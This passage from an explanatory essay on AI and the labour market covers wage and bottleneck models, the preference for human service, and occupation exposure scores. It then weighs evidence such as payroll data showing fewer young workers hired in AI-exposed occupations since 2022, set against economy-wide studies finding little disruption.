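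A_h × (A_h ÷ A_r)^((1 − α) ÷ α)

With α at two-thirds, the wage grows at about 1.5 times the rate at which people's tools improve (the growth rate of A_h), minus half the rate at which robots improve (the growth rate of A_r). If robots improve by 10% a year and people's tools by 2%, wages fall by 2% a year (3% − 5%) and halve in about 35 years. To keep wages from falling, people's tools must improve at least a third as fast as robots.

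The model assumes that robots and workers produce exactly the same thing. If the economy needs something that only people can supply, the result can reverse.

### Bottlenecks

Jones calls the tasks that machines can't do well *bottlenecks*, because they limit how much the whole process can produce, and argues that the money goes to them. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, where machines do most of the work, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, which still need many workers.

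Automation has been good for labour so far. Machines took over most farm work, but real income per worker is about 25 times higher than in the late eighteenth century, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income. Computers are everywhere, but business spending on computer equipment and software has peaked at about 4% of the economy because computing is cheap.

Jones concludes that workers should want any AI that replaces them to be far better than they are. An invented example shows why. A consultant charges $50 an hour and takes ten hours to write a report, so the report costs $500. AI then takes over eight of the ten hours:

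| | AI slightly cheaper than the consultant | AI far cheaper than the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI for each hour of work replaced | $45 | $1 |
| Total paid for AI | $360 | $8 |
| Total paid to the consultant | $100 | $100 |
| Price of the report | $460 | $108 |
| Consultant's share of the price | 22% | 93% |
| Elasticity of demand that would keep consultants' jobs | About 19 | About 1.05 |

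In both cases, consultants lose eight hours of work on each report, so customers would have to buy five times as many reports to keep them all employed. With a price cut of 8%, almost nobody would do that, and the AI's owner would collect most of the money. With a price cut of 78%, demand might grow enough. If it doesn't, customers still save $392 per report, which they can spend on things other people make.

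Jones expects most AI to be far cheaper than people wherever it works at all, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. His worry about "marginally better" AI still matters, because it means pessimists can make their case without assuming superhuman AI. An AI just good enough to replace office workers could lower their pay without making everyone else much richer.

The farming comparison may also make the move to the bottleneck look easier than it is. Former farm workers could take factory and shop jobs with little training. Jones thinks robots are far from doing some hospital work, such as inserting drips, moving patients and changing bedsheets. A displaced tax adviser could learn to do some of that, but probably wouldn't earn a tax adviser's pay, especially if many others made the same move. High spending on a bottleneck also gives inventors a strong reason to automate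 it next.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Some work might remain however good machines become, because customers prefer people to do it. Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, makes this case in the think tank's podcast *AI and the Human Touch* (2026). The player piano automated piano playing in the 1890s, but hotels and restaurants still hire pianists. Film soundtracks ended the job of playing music in cinemas, but the United States now has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most on record.

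Ozimek suspects that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. Americans eat out more than ever, even though restaurants need many workers, and a bar near him where customers poured their own beer went out of business. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also think the desire for human company is the strongest reason to expect human work to last. Much else on their 2015 list of human advantages is now out of date, including computers' weakness at coming up with useful ideas.

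The preference for work done by people is real, but Ozimek himself says it is hard to quantify. Musicians make up only about one in 800 American workers. Ozimek also praises a restaurant chain where customers can pay on a tablet. They keep the part of the service they value, but each waiter can serve more tables. With much office work, such as reconciling accounts, few people care who does it.

Albrecht's reply to the horse comparison combines this argument with the one about bottlenecks. When AI makes something cheaper, people spend the "saved dollar" elsewhere, and he expects some of it to pay for human work. He argues that people would end up like horses only if none of the money anyone spends reached a worker at any stage of production.

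He gives a lower bound. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and 30% of the spending on the rest pays for human work:

labour's share = 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%

Albrecht admits that this is no utopia and offers it only as a minimum, but it is a very low one. Workers now receive about two-thirds of income. If their share fell to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about fifteenfold for them to earn as much in total as they do today. Zero is also too strict a test, since even horses didn't reach it. There were still 3 million in 1960, and some still race or give rides. An 89% fall in the demand for workers would be a catastrophe, but Albrecht's definition wouldn't count it.

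His evidence about where the savings go is more persuasive. Most American consumer spending was on goods in 1929, and about two-thirds is now on services, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. One study he cites attributes more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices, which suggests people want more services as they get richer. He also reports that industries that use a lot of software pay 67% of their income to workers, while those that use little pay 55%. This is weaker evidence, because office-based industries buy software for the staff they already have.

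The economist Philip Trammell doubts that the pattern will last, and Albrecht takes his objection seriously. Trammell compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20% as new drinks appeared, though many people still liked it. AI could likewise keep inventing products that compete with live music or personal trainers.

The preference for human service also protects jobs only if customers have money to pay for it. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues model an economy in which smart machines can, under some conditions, reduce the incomes of the people who would have bought their products. Demand then falls as supply grows. In their model, careful redistribution of income between skill groups and generations can prevent this, but blunt redistribution can make it worse. If most income went to the owners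 of AI, demand for human service would depend largely on how much of it a small group of rich people wanted.

### What each side has to assume about AI

The optimistic case depends on AI leaving a lasting set of tasks that people do better or that customers want a person to do. Those tasks must also attract plenty of spending, and displaced office workers must be able to learn them before their savings run out. The comparative advantage argument doesn't require such tasks if AI capacity stays scarce, but by itself it doesn't show that people would earn a living wage.

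Pessimists who expect permanent mass unemployment will be right only if AI and robots become a cheap and plentiful substitute for people in nearly all tasks, including new ones. Those who expect only a few bad decades would be right even if AI became just slightly cheaper than office workers, as long as it did so in many occupations at once and displaced workers faster than they retire.

The good outcome and the worst one can look alike for a long time. If AI costs one cent for each hour of work it replaces and does 99% of the consultant's report, the report costs about $5.10 and the consultant still receives 98% of the price. Once AI does the last 1% too, the consultant receives nothing. Similarly, the number of American horses was still rising after the first motor trucks went on sale, so the count in those years did not show that a collapse was coming.

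## What occupation data show about AI so far

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have compared American workers in occupations that AI could affect with workers in occupations it could hardly affect. Total employment in the occupations AI could affect has kept growing, but it has fallen among people in their early twenties. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

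### How an occupation gets an exposure score

An *exposure score* estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Many scores start from the task lists in O\*NET, which contain more than 20,000 task statements (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025, *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*).

A widely used score called β comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. A task counts in full if a language model can do it directly and as half if the model would need extra software, as *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains. In its simplest form:

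β = (tasks a model can do directly + ½ × tasks it can do with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 tasks. A model can do eight directly, could do six with extra software and can't do the other six. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the score is (8 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.55. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths.

The same calculation can be applied to the engine, which removed two of a wagon driver's six main tasks (feeding the horses and managing the team), for a score of 0.33. It removed all of a hostler's tasks, for a score of 1. The scores correctly rank the hostler's job as more at risk, but nobody could have predicted from them that the combined number of teamsters and motor drivers would more than double between 1910 and 1930.

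Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an older score from the abilities an occupation requires. According to *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), they describe it as agnostic about the consequences of exposure. Its correlation with β is 0.85 across 889 occupations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead counts how often people use Claude for each O\*NET task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of scores and finds marked differences. Anthropic's data, for example, give high exposure to teaching and coaching, so whether a teacher counts as exposed can depend on which score a researcher uses.

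### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence of harm comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who first published their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample covers firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by β and measured the change in employment from November 2022 to June 2026:

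| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with other young workers, their employment would have grown 10%. The shortfall is therefore

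1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that allowed for shocks to individual firms, which was 13% in the July 2025 data. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors now prefer the simple comparison because it needs no modelling choices. The within-firm estimates were also sensitive to how they processed the data.

Older censuses require some of the same processing. ADP had no job title for about 30% of the sample, so the researchers filled gaps with the same worker's occupation code from another month where they could. They also used a crosswalk to convert the scores from the 2018 occupation codes to ADP's 2010 codes. The raw results barely changed when they improved these steps.

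Employers caused the shortfall of young workers in occupations exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them. Workers have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, and among the young this drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If young people were avoiding exposed jobs, as young men avoided driving horses, employers should have had to raise starting pay. But base pay changed little, and starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

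The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data, which separate uses of Claude that substitute for a worker from uses that complement one. Occupations one standard deviation higher on the substitution measure had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4% at ages 26 to 30 and under 1% for workers over 50. Occupations where people mostly use Claude as a complement showed no such decline, and workers in their forties did slightly better in them. Claude itself labeled the uses, and the data cover only one company's customers, but a general hiring slump would not obviously produce this pattern.

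### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Employers were also correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic, and remote work had made it harder to train beginners. To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other features of each occupation. These estimates cover workers aged 22 to 25 in firms that appear in the data from January 2018:

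| Adjustment | Employment growth relative to least exposed fifth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing, but the measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may describe office work poorly. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explains much more of the decline.

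Of the three adjustments, the one for education matters most. It halves the estimate, and with all three the result is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. If graduates have struggled because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, and then adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

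The timing also fits more than one explanation. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic gain, returning relative employment to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued after interest rates began to fall, which counts against interest rates as the main cause of the later decline.

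The American Community Survey, which covers the whole country, shows a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll records and 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. In professional, information and financial services the two gaps were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed occupations doing far better than others. Changes to the survey's population weights may explain some of that difference. The evidence of a decline is much firmer for young office workers than for young workers in general.

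Census Bureau economists have found related patterns in other records. Lee Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cautions that some of the trends may have started earlier. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a bureau working paper, sorts new graduates by college subject instead of occupation. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Sorting by subject keeps a computer science graduate who ends up working in a café in the computer science group, whereas occupation data would count that person only as a café worker.

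### The economy as a whole

Studies of all workers find little or no disruption. The Budget Lab at Yale University and the Brookings Institution compared how the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's release with how it changed after personal computers and the internet arrived. They used a dissimilarity index, which in its standard form is half of churn. It gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. The mix was changing only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than in the earlier periods.

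NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that the team also found steady shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and no rise in exposure among the unemployed. A Yale report that Fortune (2026) covered in February described "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that Yale's June 2026 update reached much the same conclusion.

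In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford University's SIEPR, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal report that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. They interpret this as a general weakening of the job market. They also cite a Census Bureau survey in which only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their staffing, with as many gains as losses.

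Other evidence is more favourable to AI but harder to interpret. A study by the payments company Ramp found that firms that bought AI services increased employment by about 10% over the next two years. Semafor reports that their entry-level employment grew even faster. But firms that are already expanding may be more likely to buy new software, which would make their growth look like an effect of AI.

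These results can be true alongside the 19% shortfall. In the payroll sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. The difference between growing 10% and shrinking 11% is 21 points, so the number of missing jobs is at most

10% × 57% × 21% = 1.2% of all employment

An index of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a change that small. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Yale and Brookings researchers say their method might miss a small fire on the stove but would detect a burning house.

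### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* jointly with RAISE US, an organisation that Gina Raimondo, who used to be US commerce secretary, helped to found. The report extends the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compares it with the actual number of jobs (described in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). On that trend, the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

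The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with the payroll study, although the researchers accept that interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall.

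The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the trend. If trend growth in white-collar employment from 2019 to 2026 were 0.3 percentage points a year lower, predicted employment would be about 2% lower and the shortfall would drop to about 800,000. Other baselines make it larger. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that core white-collar industries added 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. If the earlier pace had continued, there would have been about 2.5 million more jobs by May 2026. Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, reached twice the November figure earlier in the year in *Three Million Missing Jobs*.

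Levanon counted jobs by industry. About 2 million of his 3 million missing jobs are in professional and business services, a group that includes office cleaners and security guards who work for contractors but excludes an accountant at a car factory. Part of any shortfall measured this way may therefore be unrelated to office work.

### What occupation data can miss

Tasks can change a great deal while the job title and the number of workers stay the same. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, but the United States has a shortage of radiologists. A count of radiologists would not show how their work has changed, and it would show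 no sign of displacement. A Danish study that SIEPR cites used better data, which linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records. It found that AI had reorganised workers' tasks and time but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. The blogger Dave Friedman argues that Yale's finding of little disruption mainly reflects the limits of job categories. He may be right, but changes that the categories miss are not evidence of lost jobs.

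Hiring can also fall long before total employment does. In the earlier example, people work from 22 to 62 and 2.5% of the occupation retires each year. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, the occupation shrinks by only 0.5% a year, or 2% after four years. By then the group aged 22 to 25 is 20% smaller, because all of its members were hired after the cut. This is close to the pattern in the payroll records, but any long hiring slowdown would show up among the young first, whatever caused it.

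Unemployment rates by occupation respond even more slowly. The statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job in accounting isn't counted as an unemployed accountant. SIEPR's comparison of the most and least exposed occupations therefore leaves out many of the people a hiring freeze would hurt most. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that unemployment rates and unemployment insurance claims also respond to disasters, seasons and the wider economy, which makes a change in them difficult to trace to AI.

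Job advertisements react faster but are noisy. They are a proxy for labor demand and may not lead to hires, as *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) notes. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so factors other than its capabilities must also affect the gap.

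The scores also lag behind. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that O\*NET has an average of only 71 survey responses per occupation, and that some of its data date from 2006. A study that uses β also keeps each occupation's score fixed, however much the models improve. If AI becomes able to do new tasks, the occupations that contain them stay in the "less exposed" group, and any harm there makes the measured gap too small. The payroll study partly avoids this problem by repeating its analysis with five other scores. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% with each of them.

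### No break with the past, or an early sign

Optimists and pessimists can accept every number in the payroll study and still disagree about what AI is doing to jobs. An optimist can argue that AI has changed little, since employment is growing, the occupational mix is shifting at about its usual speed, and one small age group has a problem that began during the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews the research and calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. A pessimist can answer that employers have stopped recruiting for the tasks AI does best, and that the start of a larger decline would look like this.

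Better measurements would make the two accounts predict different things:

| Measurement | If AI is the main cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| The gap among people aged 22 to 25, as interest rates fall | Persists or widens | Narrows |
| People whose schooling the pandemic disrupted, followed as they age | Catch up once they have experience, while new entrants struggle | Keep their disadvantage, while later entrants do better |
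| Similar firms that adopt AI at different times | Junior hiring falls after each firm adopts it | Junior hiring falls at the same time everywhere |
| Records of every employer, with ages and occupations | Exposed young workers are missing everywhere | Many have moved to firms outside the payroll sample |

The evidence on interest rates currently favours AI as the explanation, because the gap has kept widening since rates began to fall. Researchers have less evidence on the other three explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would frequently record every job in the country, along with each worker's age and occupation. They can't match their own records to firms' use of AI because ADP removes the firms' identities.

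Comparing firms by the date they adopted AI would also need care because, as Revelio Labs points out, employers may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI. Researchers studying telephone operators could compare cities, because AT&T introduced dial service one city at a time. ChatGPT became available almost everywhere in the United States on the same day, so there is no comparable city without it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors instead grouped states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. But states where people use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

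Measuring tasks directly would help distinguish a changed job from a disappearing one. Meisenbacher and his co-authors extracted tasks, skills and pay from 155 million American job advertisements from 2015 to 2025 and arranged them by month. With records like these, researchers could see whether employers have removed tasks that AI can do from junior jobs or stopped advertising those jobs altogether.
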